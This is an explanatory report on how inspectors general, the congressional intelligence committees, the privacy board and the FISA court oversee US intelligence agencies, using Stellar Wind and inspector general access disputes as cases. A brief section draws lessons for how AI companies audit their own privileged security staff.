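# How Inspectors General, Congress and the Privacy Board Oversee US Intelligence Agencies, and What Their Record Shows for AI Companies

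## Who oversees US intelligence agencies, and why it bears on AI companies

Several US government agencies secretly collect information about people. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which does both intelligence and police work inside the country. Three kinds of overseer check these agencies from outside their chains of command. An inspector general works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence authorize the agencies' budgets and draft the laws they work under. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, or privacy board) is a five-seat federal body that reviews how counterterrorism programs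 affect privacy and liberty.

Citizens, journalists and courts can check much of what a government does because they can see it, but they cannot see secret surveillance. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976 led by Frank Church of Idaho, explained the difference in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) by comparing secret surveillance with older abuses. When the government prosecuted its critics under the Sedition Act of 1798, or interned 120,000 Japanese-Americans during the Second World War, it acted openly, so the victims knew what was happening to them and could go to court. A person whose letters an agency copies may never suspect it, and so may never challenge it.

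Congress and successive presidents have therefore delegated oversight to a small number of people with access to secret information. The public can see little of what these overseers do, so somebody has to check them as well. The overseers also depend on the agencies for documents, and often for the rooms and computers they use.

A person needs two permissions to see the government's most sensitive classified work. The first is a clearance, which allows access to classified information up to a given level, such as secret or top secret. The second is a read-in, which covers a single program. An overseer with the highest clearance may therefore not know that a particular program exists. For some matters, the president may brief only the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both chambers, plus the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee) instead of the full committees.

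### How the system arose

Congress barely oversaw the CIA for the agency's first three decades. A 1949 law exempted the agency from disclosing its personnel, budget and operations, which Congress normally examines when it reviews an agency. Two Senate subcommittees were responsible for oversight. According to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026), they met rarely and behind closed doors, typically with only the chair and the CIA director present, and kept no records. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana proposed a joint committee in 1953, but the senior senators who ran the existing arrangement resisted, and the Senate rejected his plan in 1956 by 59 votes to 27. Oversight was weak partly because the senators entitled to ask questions preferred not to. Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts, one of those who resisted, said he knew as much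 about the CIA's activities as it was wise for him to know.

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar and civil rights activists at home, in violation of its charter. On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create an eleven-member committee with broad power to investigate, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode. The Church Committee, as it became known, held public hearings that fall and published its final report in April 1976. The report ran to six volumes and 2,702 pages, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The committee released it although President Gerald Ford wanted the public to have only a summary.

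The scale of what the committee found explains why Congress acted. FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Between 1953 and 1973, the CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 first-class letters and used them to build a computerized index of almost 1.5 million names. From 1947 to 1975, three telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA millions of private telegrams. The FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organization, for more than 25 years to learn whether it had Communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to steer clear of them.

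The FBI conducted over 500,000 investigations of supposed "subversives" between 1960 and 1974, but the government prosecuted nobody in that period under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow.

The Church Committee blamed presidents and attorneys general for giving the agencies broad mandates and little supervision, and Congress for seldom asking what its appropriations paid for. It also blamed the agencies for hiding improper activities from the officials above them or disclosing only the less questionable parts. The mail-opening program is the clearest example. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI told President Richard Nixon, in a document they both signed, that opening mail was illegal and, falsely, that it had stopped. Even a president who wanted to supervise the program would have been relying on a false report. They asked to resume the program, and Nixon agreed.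 He withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters.

Reform still nearly failed. The Senate Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to replace the proposed oversight committee with another temporary study panel, and Mansfield, by then majority leader, had to arrange a compromise. On May 19, 1976, the Senate created its permanent intelligence committee, by 72 votes to 22 according to Time's *A Watchdog at Last*. Eight of the fifteen seats went to members of four older committees that had fought to keep their jurisdiction. The new committee got sole legislative and budget authority over the CIA, but had to share authority over military intelligence with the Armed Services Committee and over the FBI with the Judiciary Committee. The Senate limited members to eight years on the committee. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, who helped write the measure, argued that long-serving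 members might acquire a vested interest in the agencies and become their apologists. The House set up its own committee in 1977.

*The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) describes the Inspector General Act of 1978 as one of the reforms that followed the Watergate scandal. Congress wanted officials who would conduct independent audits and investigations, detect waste and fraud, and keep both agency heads and Congress informed. More than seventy inspector general offices now exist, with over 14,000 employees. The general act did not cover the CIA, which had its own internal inspector general. In 1989 Congress made that office a statutory one under a presidential appointee, with powers now set out in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. In 2010 Congress added an inspector general for the whole intelligence community,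 within the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies.

Inspectors general were deliberately placed inside the agencies they oversee, which gives them more access but less independence. *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*, an essay in the online law and policy journal Just Security, presents access as the main argument for keeping them there, because their staff can open files on an agency's own computer systems without asking anyone to send them. But the president can fire inspectors general, and he fired seventeen in the first week of his second term. The essay favors moving them to Congress, where the Government Accountability Office already audits federal agencies, but concedes that they might then have to give up law enforcement powers, such as making arrests.

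The privacy board grew out of the attacks of September 11, 2001. The national commission that investigated them recommended such a body in 2004, and the government set one up that year inside the Executive Office of the President. Critics objected that it looked like an appendage of the presidency, according to Hatch (2012), *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a report for Congress's research service. Congress rebuilt it in 2007 as an independent agency. Its charter, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, starts from the finding that a shift of power toward the government "calls for an enhanced system of checks and balances". Only the chair of the five-member board works full time, according to the board's *History and Mission* page.

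### What each overseer can and cannot do

The table lists the formal powers. The entry for the intelligence community's inspector general is based on the U.S. Code section *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, which is very similar to the CIA provision.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Reports to | Can demand | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA inspector general | The president, with Senate consent | The CIA director and, through the director, the intelligence committees | All CIA records; testimony from staff and contractors; documents from private parties by subpoena | Subpoena a government agency; continue an inquiry that the director halts on national security grounds |
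| Inspector general of the intelligence community | The president, with Senate consent | The Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence committees | The same, for programs under the Director; secrecy level alone is no ground for refusal | Subpoena a government agency; continue an inquiry that the Director halts on national security grounds |
| Intelligence committees | The leaders of each chamber | The Senate and the House | Reports on intelligence activities; documents and witnesses, by subpoena if need be | End a program alone, since a ban or a cut in funds takes an act of Congress |
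| Privacy board | The president, with Senate consent; at most three of five members from one party | The president, Congress and, as far as secrecy allows, the public | Records and interviews from any executive agency | Issue its own subpoenas (it must ask the Attorney General); demand access to covert action; muster a quorum with fewer than three members |

These bodies can investigate an agency and report what they find to those who can act on it, whether the agency's head, the president, Congress or the voters. None of them can order the agency to stop what it is doing. The inspector general is the least independent of the three, because the law places the office under the "general supervision" of the director whose agency it inspects.

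Congress tried to make up for limits on inspectors general by requiring reports to its intelligence committees. A CIA director who halts an inquiry must send the committees a statement of the reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may send them comments on it. An inspector general who has exhausted every other way of getting significant documents must tell the committees immediately.

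Inspectors general also handle complaints from employees who want to reach Congress. These complaints fall under the legal category of "urgent concern," which covers serious or flagrant problems and breaches of law in intelligence activities, false statements to Congress, and reprisals against people who report such things, but not policy disagreements.

### The surveillance court and two programs

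A fourth institution, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court), can refuse permission for surveillance in advance. Congress created it in 1978, and the Chief Justice picks its judges from the federal trial courts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government must normally show the court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent, with no opposing party present. The judges can reject an application or require changes to it, and a separate court reviews denials. The judges are much less able to see what happens afterwards, because they learn of breaches largely from the government. It reports them as compliance incidents, meaning violations of surveillance rules that an agency itself has recorded.

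Two programs recur in the history of this oversight. One is collection under Section 702, a 2008 law that allowed the agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their exchanges with Americans. The surveillance court approved the procedures once a year rather than approving each target. The collection covered hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public (2026). The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until March 17, 2027, and in late November Congress was still divided over renewal, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

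The NSA's phone-records program collected Americans' call records in bulk. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but did not include the conversations. The surveillance court began approving the program in secret in 2006. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, made it public in 2013, and Congress ended it by law in 2015.

### The regress of auditors

A company that develops advanced AI has a version of the same problem in its security team, the staff who protect its models, hold administrator rights on its systems and monitor how other employees use them. These staff need privileged access, which lets them read, change or switch off what ordinary users cannot. A dishonest member of the team could use it to copy a model and then delete the log entry that recorded the copying. An auditor brought in to examine the logs needs much of the same access, and becomes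 one more person who might leak, make mistakes or grow too friendly with the team. A second auditor, hired to check the first, would be in the same position. This is the regress of auditors, the problem that every auditor seems to need another.

An institution can't keep adding overseers to check its overseers, so at some point it must either trust the last one or have several parties watch one another. US intelligence oversight has mostly taken the second approach for about fifty years, under heavy secrecy and with overseers who depend on the people they check. Its history is therefore some of the best evidence available on how such arrangements work. But the intelligence committees can issue subpoenas and help decide an agency's budget, powers that an outside auditor working under a company's contract would lack. A safeguard that failed even with those powers behind it is therefore unlikely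 to work for a company, while one that succeeded may have depended on them and would need a separate argument before a company relied on it.

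## Clearances and access to secret programs

Overseers can examine only the programs they know about, and the executive branch decides who may know about the most secret ones. The best-documented case is Stellar Wind, the warrantless surveillance program that President George W. Bush ordered in October 2001. Congress later required the inspectors general of five agencies to reconstruct the program's history, including who had known about it.

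### How an overseer gets in

Members of Congress can see classified information because they hold office, without a background investigation, though members of the House must swear an oath of secrecy. Committee staff need clearances. Executive branch investigators check their backgrounds, and the committee then decides whether to clear them, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. An inspector general's staff get their clearances through the agency they inspect, as its other employees do.

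Access to a secret program requires a separate read-in, in which a person is approved for that one program, is briefed on it and usually signs a nondisclosure agreement, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), written jointly by five Offices of Inspectors General.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), which the *Guardian* published in 2013 from Edward Snowden's documents, details the procedure for Stellar Wind. An NSA program manager approved or rejected each access request for people who worked on the program at the NSA, the CIA or the FBI. A security officer then ran a check, and the person signed the agreement. Security staff reviewed the list of people with access every quarter, and anyone who changed jobs had to justify access again.

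An analyst needed a manager's consent to join the program, but Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, needed White House approval to admit a member of Congress, a judge of the surveillance court or his own inspector general. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel at the time, told investigators that President Bush personally decided every request from people outside the program's operations.

Overseers who are denied access to a program have few remedies. An inspector general can ask the agency's head to press the White House, or turn to the intelligence committees, which can issue subpoenas, withhold money or delay nominations. But an inspector general who has never heard of a program cannot complain that its files are missing, and a member of Congress who learns of it in a restricted briefing is not allowed to tell the colleagues whose votes are needed for a subpoena.

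### Who knew about Stellar Wind

President Bush signed the first authorization for Stellar Wind on October 4, 2001. It allowed the NSA to intercept calls and emails entering or leaving the United States, without an order from the surveillance court, when the agency suspected a link to terrorism. It also let the agency collect records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk. Bush renewed it every month or two until the last authorization expired on February 1, 2007. The phone-records program that the surveillance court approved in 2006 began as part of Stellar Wind.

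Many people gained access to the program despite its secrecy. About 90 NSA employees had access within a week, more than 190 people within a month and over 500 by June 2002. The NSA Office of the Inspector General counted a total of 3,033 by January 2007. Of these, 2,863 worked for the NSA, the CIA or the FBI. Another 60 were from Congress and 14 from the surveillance court, and most of them got access late. The dates below are mainly from a timeline that the office attached to its final report.

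| Date | Who learned of the program | Time since it began |
|---|---|---|
| October 25, 2001 | The chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee | 3 weeks |
| January 31, 2002 | The surveillance court's presiding judge | 4 months |
| August 2002 | The NSA's inspector general | 10 months |
| December 2005 | The public, from the *New York Times* | 4 years, 2 months |
| January 2006 | The surveillance court's other judges | 4 years, 3 months |
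| March to May 2006 | Most other members of the intelligence committees | About 4½ years |
| June 2006 | The privacy board, then still part of the president's office | 4 years, 8 months |
| During 2006 | The Justice Department's inspector general | 4 to 5 years |

The NSA's inspector general was responsible for auditing the agency's programs, but hundreds of people knew about this one before he did. His office could not determine why. The NSA's general counsel said the president would not allow him to be told sooner. Hayden thought telling him had seemed inappropriate while nobody knew how long the program would last. The inspector general, Joel Brenner, noted that he had taken the post only in April 2002, so the agency or the White House may have hesitated to tell someone new to the job, or the acting official before him. By August 2002 Hayden wanted regular oversight, and he recalled having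 to "make a case" to the White House for it.

Once Brenner's office had access to the program, it found that secrecy had caused problems. Hayden kept the president's order in a safe, and even the official who approved targets for interception could not read it. In two early cases, staff unintentionally violated the order, largely because they had never seen its terms. Brenner's office thought it unreasonable to hold people to an order they had not seen, so it recommended written instructions instead of punishment. David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, still refused to show the staff the terms, so in March 2003 Hayden began issuing letters that explained them.

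The second problem concerned reporting. Every quarter the NSA had to report unlawful surveillance to the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president. In February 2003 Brenner's office learned that the agency had left out breaches under Stellar Wind because none of the overseers who should have received the report had been read in to the program. Meanwhile, the NSA had been telling the board that its director knew of no unlawful surveillance beyond what its reports described. From March 2003 the agency added an exception to that statement for whatever the director had disclosed to the president. It reported the breaches to the president's counsel, in 14 notices by October 2006, so outside the NSA they went only to the White House that had ordered the program. The Senate intelligence committee did not receive several of Brenner's investigation reports until May 2006, and the House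 committee did not receive them until January 2008.

### The legal opinion that the NSA could not read

John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal case for the program by himself. That office tells the president and federal agencies what the law allows, and normally has several lawyers review each opinion. By the end of 2003, Yoo, the attorney general and three colleagues were the only Justice Department officials outside the FBI who had been given access to the program. Yoo's supervisor never received access. The fullest account is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement* (2009). Congress received it as a classified document, and the public got a partly declassified version only in 2015, after the *New York Times* sued for it, according to the inspector general's announcement.

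The NSA asked for the opinion twice. A few weeks after the program began, its general counsel, Robert Deitz, called Addington, who read him a paragraph or two over a secure telephone. Brenner later wanted the opinion for an audit, and at a meeting on December 8, 2003, he and the NSA's deputy general counsel asked to see it. Addington, who had turned up unexpectedly, refused and said that any request had to come from Hayden himself. Hayden told investigators that he had never asked for the opinion or read it.

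Brenner and the NSA's lawyers said this had not hampered them, because they could judge the program's legality for themselves. But Brenner found it strange to run a program that everyone knew raised legal questions without knowing the legal theory behind it.

Later events suggest that the lack of review mattered more than they acknowledged. Patrick Philbin, who took over Yoo's role in May 2003, concluded that Yoo had described some of the NSA's collection inaccurately. Yoo had also ignored a provision of the 1978 surveillance law that expressly covers wartime. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October, thought the NSA might have caught such mistakes early if anyone had shown it the memos. By the time the two lawyers finished their reassessment, the attorney general had certified the program about 20 times on Yoo's advice.

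In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify the program as it stood. By then the NSA had collected data for nearly two and a half years on a legal basis that failed the first time a second lawyer checked it. Bush renewed the program anyway, and several senior officials came close to resigning. On March 19 he withdrew the authority to collect internet records in bulk, the part that Goldsmith's office had found unlawful. The surveillance court allowed that collection again in July, under an order that restricted its sources and the number of people with access.

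### What the congressional briefings achieved

The White House told four congressional leaders about Stellar Wind within three weeks of its start, far sooner than it told the NSA's inspector general. The NSA gave members of Congress and their staff about 49 briefings over the life of the program, but only 17 came before newspapers reported on it in December 2005. Hayden said the briefings lasted as long as the listeners wanted, and that nobody had ever told him to stop the program.

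When members of Congress are briefed on a secret program they can't discuss, their silence is weak evidence that they approve of it. On July 17, 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's secret surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, because he could not consult staff or counsel, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms and released it after the program became public. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so Rockefeller could have described the program on the Senate floor, but that would have exposed the whole operation to question part of it. His other option was to complain to the people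 who had briefed him, and he did.

On March 10, 2004, Cheney called the Gang of Eight to the White House for a briefing. The Justice Department was refusing to certify the program, and the authorization was due to expire the next day. Nobody invited the department's lawyers to explain their objections. Gonzales later said that the meeting's purpose was to find a legislative fix, not to debate the law. According to notes he wrote a few days afterwards, Representative Jane Harman suggested that another branch of government should have a role in checking the program, and Representative Nancy Pelosi worried about giving the president total discretion. Gonzales nonetheless testified in 2007 that the consensus had been to continue. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Senator Tom Daschle publicly disputed this. The Justice Department's inspector general did not interview the congressional leaders, so the inspector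 general's report left the disagreement unresolved.

On March 11, Hayden had to decide whether to continue the program without the attorney general's signature. He continued it, and one of his three reasons was that the eight members of Congress he had briefed the day before supported it. They had heard one side of a legal dispute and could not ask anyone for advice about it, yet their support helped to replace the approval that the Justice Department had withheld.

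### The ethics inquiry that could not begin

The clearest case of denied access stopping a review came after the surveillance program was public. Early in 2006, members of Congress led by Representative Maurice Hinchey of New York asked for an investigation of the Justice Department lawyers who had approved the surveillance. The department's inspector general had no jurisdiction over its lawyers' legal advice, so the request went to the Office of Professional Responsibility, the department's internal ethics office. Its head, H. Marshall Jarrett, wrote to Hinchey that May that he had closed the inquiry because his staff could not get clearances for the program.

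On July 18, 2006, Gonzales, by then attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the president decided who got access in all such cases. Jarrett had already protested inside the department that the agents and lawyers investigating the leak to the *New York Times* had received the same clearances promptly. Jarrett had no way to appeal, and his office reported to the attorney general, whose own role in the program was within the scope of his office's inquiry.

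Jarrett's staff received their clearances in November 2007, days after Michael Mukasey succeeded Gonzales, and reopened the case. The ethics office had still not finished when the five inspectors general published their joint report in July 2009, more than three years after Hinchey's request.

### Whether narrow read-ins are worth their cost

The argument for limiting read-ins is that each additional person might leak the program. A leak would show targets which communications the NSA could reach and expose the companies helping it. Gonzales told the Justice Department's inspector general that only "absolutely essential" people should be read in. He included the staff who ran the program, but thought additional lawyers were less valuable because all lawyers "have opinions." The White House also had some reason to worry about leaks from Congress. In June 2002, news organizations reported the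 words of two intercepted messages within about a day of Hayden describing them to a closed congressional inquiry.

However, none of the known disclosures of Stellar Wind itself came from overseers. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had not been given access to the program, told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he had tipped off the *Times*. Snowden worked for an NSA contractor. Gonzales took his notes of the Gang of Eight briefing home, and later kept them in a safe that was not approved for material so secret. Nobody can count the leaks that exclusion prevented, but admitting the NSA's inspector general or a second lawyer would have added one person to the several hundred who already had access, which weighs against Gonzales's argument. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General did not believe that admitting a few more lawyers would have endangered national security.

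Narrow access also made the program less useful. CIA officials told their inspector general that too few working-level staff had access to make full use of it, according to the annexes by the Offices of Inspectors General (2009). Narrow access also left the surveillance court's workload uneven, because only the presiding judge knew which applications might rest on the program's intelligence.

Critics suspect that the White House kept read-ins narrow to avoid review, and some evidence supports them. Hayden told Cheney at the outset that he had no doubt the program was lawful but worried about the politics. Daniel Levin, who later ran the Office of Legal Counsel, understood why the program was politically sensitive but not why it was so sensitive operationally. James Comey, who had refused to certify the program as deputy attorney general, thought the White House "got what they ordered" by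 asking Yoo alone. But the motive remains unproven, because Addington, Yoo and the attorney general of the time, John Ashcroft, gave the inspectors general no interviews. The White House also read in four congressional leaders within weeks, and the NSA's inspector general when Hayden pressed for it. It need not have done so if its only aim was to escape scrutiny.

Fear of leaks is the least convincing explanation for the 2006 refusal, because Bush had by then confirmed the interception program himself and the NSA was briefing dozens of members of Congress. The refusal kept the only office with authority over the lawyers' conduct from investigating it for about eighteen months.

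The Justice Department's inspector general recommended that future attorneys general press hard to have more people read into a secret program when they need them, and that the White House approve enough people for a careful legal review, as far as national security allows. Under both recommendations, the White House would still decide who gets access.

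## What agencies must tell their overseers

The White House decides who gets access to a secret program, but it does not fully control what overseers learn. Federal law requires the president and the agencies to report some information to Congress without being asked, and to hand over more when an overseer requests it. The duty to report unasked matters because overseers can only request information about a program if they have some reason to think it exists.

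### Reports to the intelligence committees

The duty to volunteer information comes from the oversight rules in the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress added in 1980 and replaced in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of the country's intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The president must also promptly report any illegal activity and any steps to correct it. Agencies do not need the committees' approval to begin an activity.

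The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* places a parallel duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies. They must also give either committee any material it requests for its work. Since 2001 they have had to report significant planned activities and significant failures in writing, with the facts and an explanation of why each matters. In 2010 Congress specified that the committees can request the legal basis for an activity, so a committee could ask for reasoning like John Yoo's on Stellar Wind.

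Agency heads owe the committees information only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. But the same act provides that nothing in it authorizes an agency to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. The two provisions conflict if "due regard" allows an agency to hide a program entirely. They fit together better if it affects only how an agency tells the committees, such as how many people it briefs and where. Neither provision names anyone to settle the question when an agency prefers the first reading.

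Congress has also tried to make sure the committees know which programs exist. The intelligence agencies call some of their most restricted work "controlled access programs." Since 2022, an agency head has had to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers before creating such a program, or a new compartment within one. The Director of National Intelligence must brief them on every program at least twice a year. Each agency head must also send them a yearly list of active and closed compartments. In December 2024 Congress barred agencies from spending money on a new program until they give notice.

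A list like this gives overseers something to ask about, but it covers only programs that the agencies create or manage under one intelligence directive. Bush created Stellar Wind by his own order, and a future president who did the same might argue that the program did not belong on the list.

### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

The strictest rules apply to covert action, activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Before a covert action begins, the president must make a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. According to the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the finding must name every agency that will take a significant part and disclose whether anyone outside the government will.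 It cannot authorize an action that has already happened, or one that would violate the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency the president may approve an action before the finding is written, but staff must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

The president must normally report the finding to both committees in writing before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States," the president may report it only to the Gang of Eight. The president may also give notice late, but must then explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion," for which the law sets no number of days.

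Observers described earlier restricted notices as oral, often cursory, and limited to committee leaders and one or two senior staff (Congressional Research Service, 2019). In 2010 Congress tightened the rules. The president must now give written reasons for limiting access, and the other committee members must receive a notice that a restricted finding exists, with a general description of it. After 180 days the president must either show the finding to all committee members or send the Gang of Eight a new statement of reasons, but nothing limits how often the president can renew the restriction. The committees left this procedure unchanged when they approved their next authorization bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

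Under these rules an ordinary committee member at least learns there is something to ask about. But the description may be vague, because it has to be consistent with the reasons for not telling the member more. The rules also do not mention staff or lawyers. Senator Jay Rockefeller could not consult either about what he had heard, and a senator in his position would probably still need the White House's permission to do so.

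The Gang of Eight procedure appears only in the rules on covert action, and the definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. Stellar Wind collected intelligence, so on a plain reading the procedure did not entitle the Bush administration to brief only a few congressional leaders about the program. The administration's best argument under the statute would have been the "due regard" clause.

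### The inspectors general's right to records

Inspectors general can get records without waiting for the agency to report to them. The Inspector General Act gives them timely access to all records available to their agency that relate to its programs. The CIA's inspector general works under a separate law with stronger terms. The office has "direct access" to records, and the director can dismiss employees who refuse to cooperate. Every six months, the inspector general must certify that the office has had full and direct access to all the information it needed, in a report that the director must pass on to the intelligence committees. The committees would therefore learn of a refusal from a missing certification, even if the inspector general could not describe the records.

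Most agency heads may not stop their inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry, but heads of agencies with sensitive work may. The CIA director and the Director of National Intelligence may do so only to protect "vital national security interests," and must give their reasons to the intelligence committees. The Attorney General has broader grounds, and may halt an inquiry that requires sensitive information about intelligence matters, undercover operations, confidential sources or open investigations if halting it is necessary to prevent disclosure or "significant impairment to the national interests," according to the U.S. Code. The Attorney General must give the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general must send them to the judiciary and government oversight committees within 30 days. The Defense Secretary may also halt the Pentagon inspector general's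 inquiries to preserve "national security interests," which need not be vital.

An official who uses these powers to block an investigation must take responsibility for it, and Congress finds out. An agency can also obstruct an investigation by delaying, or by claiming that some other law forbids it to share its files. In that case no official has to take responsibility, and Congress may not find out.

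### The dispute over the Justice Department's files

Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the department had never questioned his office's right to records before 2010 (Horowitz 2015, *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*). By then, the office had handled some of the department's most sensitive files, including those on Stellar Wind and on Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow.

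In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers decided that the office should not receive three kinds of information: grand jury material, intercepted communications, and consumer credit records that the FBI had obtained in national security investigations. They also identified about ten more kinds they might have to withhold, including information collected under the 1978 surveillance law, medical records, and information about the FBI's sources.

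The FBI had a legal argument because separate laws forbid officials to disclose each of the three kinds of information, with penalties that include discipline, contempt of court and, in some cases, criminal punishment. An employee might therefore break one law by giving an auditor a grand jury transcript and another by refusing to.

But the FBI had supplied the same kinds of records for years, and its change of position slowed the inspector general's work. Horowitz listed difficulties in reviews of the FBI's warrantless demands for records, information sharing before the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and two complaints that the FBI had retaliated against whistleblowers. His office eventually received the records in every case, but it sometimes took months, and he usually had to take the matter to the department's leaders himself.

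The leaders could release the three kinds of information only if they decided that the inspector general's review would help them manage the department. Horowitz objected that an inspector general who needs permission from the agency's leadership is not independent. The condition was also poorly suited to reviews that might embarrass the leaders.

In December 2014 Congress prohibited the Justice Department from spending money to deny its inspector general, Michael Horowitz, timely access to records. The FBI did not change its position, and Horowitz's office reported four instances in which the FBI had failed to provide records on time.

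In May 2014 the deputy attorney general had asked the Office of Legal Counsel, where Yoo had written his opinions on Stellar Wind, to settle the question. The office answered on July 20, 2015, in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information*. It first looked for exceptions in the three secrecy laws and found that these exceptions allowed disclosure to the inspector general in most cases. For example, officials could share intercepted communications when this would help the department's leaders supervise law enforcement, but not for a review with little or no connection to law enforcement.

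The office then asked whether the inspector general's right to "all records" overrode the secrecy laws in the remaining cases. It concluded that a general right of access does not override a specific, carefully drawn limit unless Congress clearly indicates that it should. It found no such indication in the Inspector General Act, and it read the legislative history as evidence against one. It thought the December 2014 spending provision was not clear enough either. The office noted that it was deciding only what the law permitted, not how much access the inspector general should have. It left open whether the department could withhold records it was free to disclose.

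Horowitz replied that, for the first time since 1978, government lawyers had concluded that "all" did not mean all. He warned that other agencies might use the same reasoning, since more than 1,000 laws restrict the disclosure of some kind of information. The Commerce Department's inspector general had already failed to complete an audit because the agency's lawyers thought sharing the records might be illegal, according to a letter from the council of inspectors general that Horowitz submitted with his testimony.

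The opinion also treated two of the department's internal overseers differently. Lawyers in the Office of Professional Responsibility, the department's ethics office, could see grand jury material because the Attorney General could in principle assign them to prosecute cases. The inspector general's lawyers could not, although two federal judges had ruled in 1998 and 1999, at the department's urging, that they qualified. In 2006 the ethics office had been the one unable to investigate, because Bush denied its staff access to Stellar Wind.

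Congress then passed another spending provision, and this time the lawyers accepted it. On April 27, 2016, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* advised that the department must disregard the three secrecy laws when its inspector general requested records. But the provision applied only until the end of the fiscal year.

### What the 2016 act fixed and what it left

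The Inspector General Empowerment Act, which President Obama signed on December 16, 2016, reversed the Office of Legal Counsel's rule. It gave inspectors general a right to records "notwithstanding any other provision of law," unless Congress passes a law that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that right. An agency can no longer withhold records from its inspector general by citing a general secrecy law.

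| Question | Under the July 2015 opinion | Under the 2016 act |
|---|---|---|
| Can an ordinary secrecy law block an inspector general? | Yes, unless one of its exceptions applies | No |
| Who decides whether the Justice Department's inspector general sees grand jury material? | A department lawyer, who must find that it would help with law enforcement duties | Nobody, since access is automatic |
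| Who decides for other inspectors general? | The opinion did not cover them | The Attorney General, within 15 days, with reasons to Congress for any refusal |
| Can the Attorney General still intervene on grounds of secrecy? | Yes, by halting an inquiry | Yes, by halting an inquiry or barring access to particular information |

The last row shows the largest gap. The Attorney General and the secretaries of Defense, the Treasury, Homeland Security and Energy may bar inspectors general from certain sensitive or national security information, according to LegiScan's *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016). The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Inspectors General Empowerment Act* (2016) described the final bill as an appropriate balance between access and Americans' privacy. The arrangement is still better than the earlier one, in which FBI lawyers could delay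 a review without any senior official having to defend the refusal to Congress. At the Justice Department, the Attorney General must now give written reasons for barring access, and the inspector general must pass them on to Congress.

Two smaller gaps remain. First, an inspector general whose agency unreasonably refuses a request must report this to the agency's head, who may be responsible for the refusal. The inspector general cannot subpoena a federal agency. Second, the stronger right to records covers only material available to the inspector general's own agency. Other agencies have to help only as far as is practicable and consistent with their existing legal restrictions and regulations. This matters because intelligence programs often involve several agencies. For example, it took five inspectors general to investigate Stellar Wind.

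### Knowing what to ask for

Even a strong right to information is of little use to overseers who do not know what to look for, and the NSA's inspector general did not know during Stellar Wind's first ten months. The intelligence committees are more exposed to this problem because they depend mostly on what agencies tell them and on what they themselves think to request. What agencies tell them can also be wrong, as when the CIA gave them inaccurate briefings about its interrogation of prisoners.

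The best-known case of an overseer asking the right question and getting a false answer involved the NSA's phone-records program. On March 12, 2013, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, testified at an open hearing of the Senate intelligence committee. Near the end of the open session (PolitiFact 2014), Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" about millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden asked again, Clapper said, "Not wittingly," and added that the agency might collect some inadvertently. Wyden said he would send more questions in writing, according to the transcript quoted by Reason.

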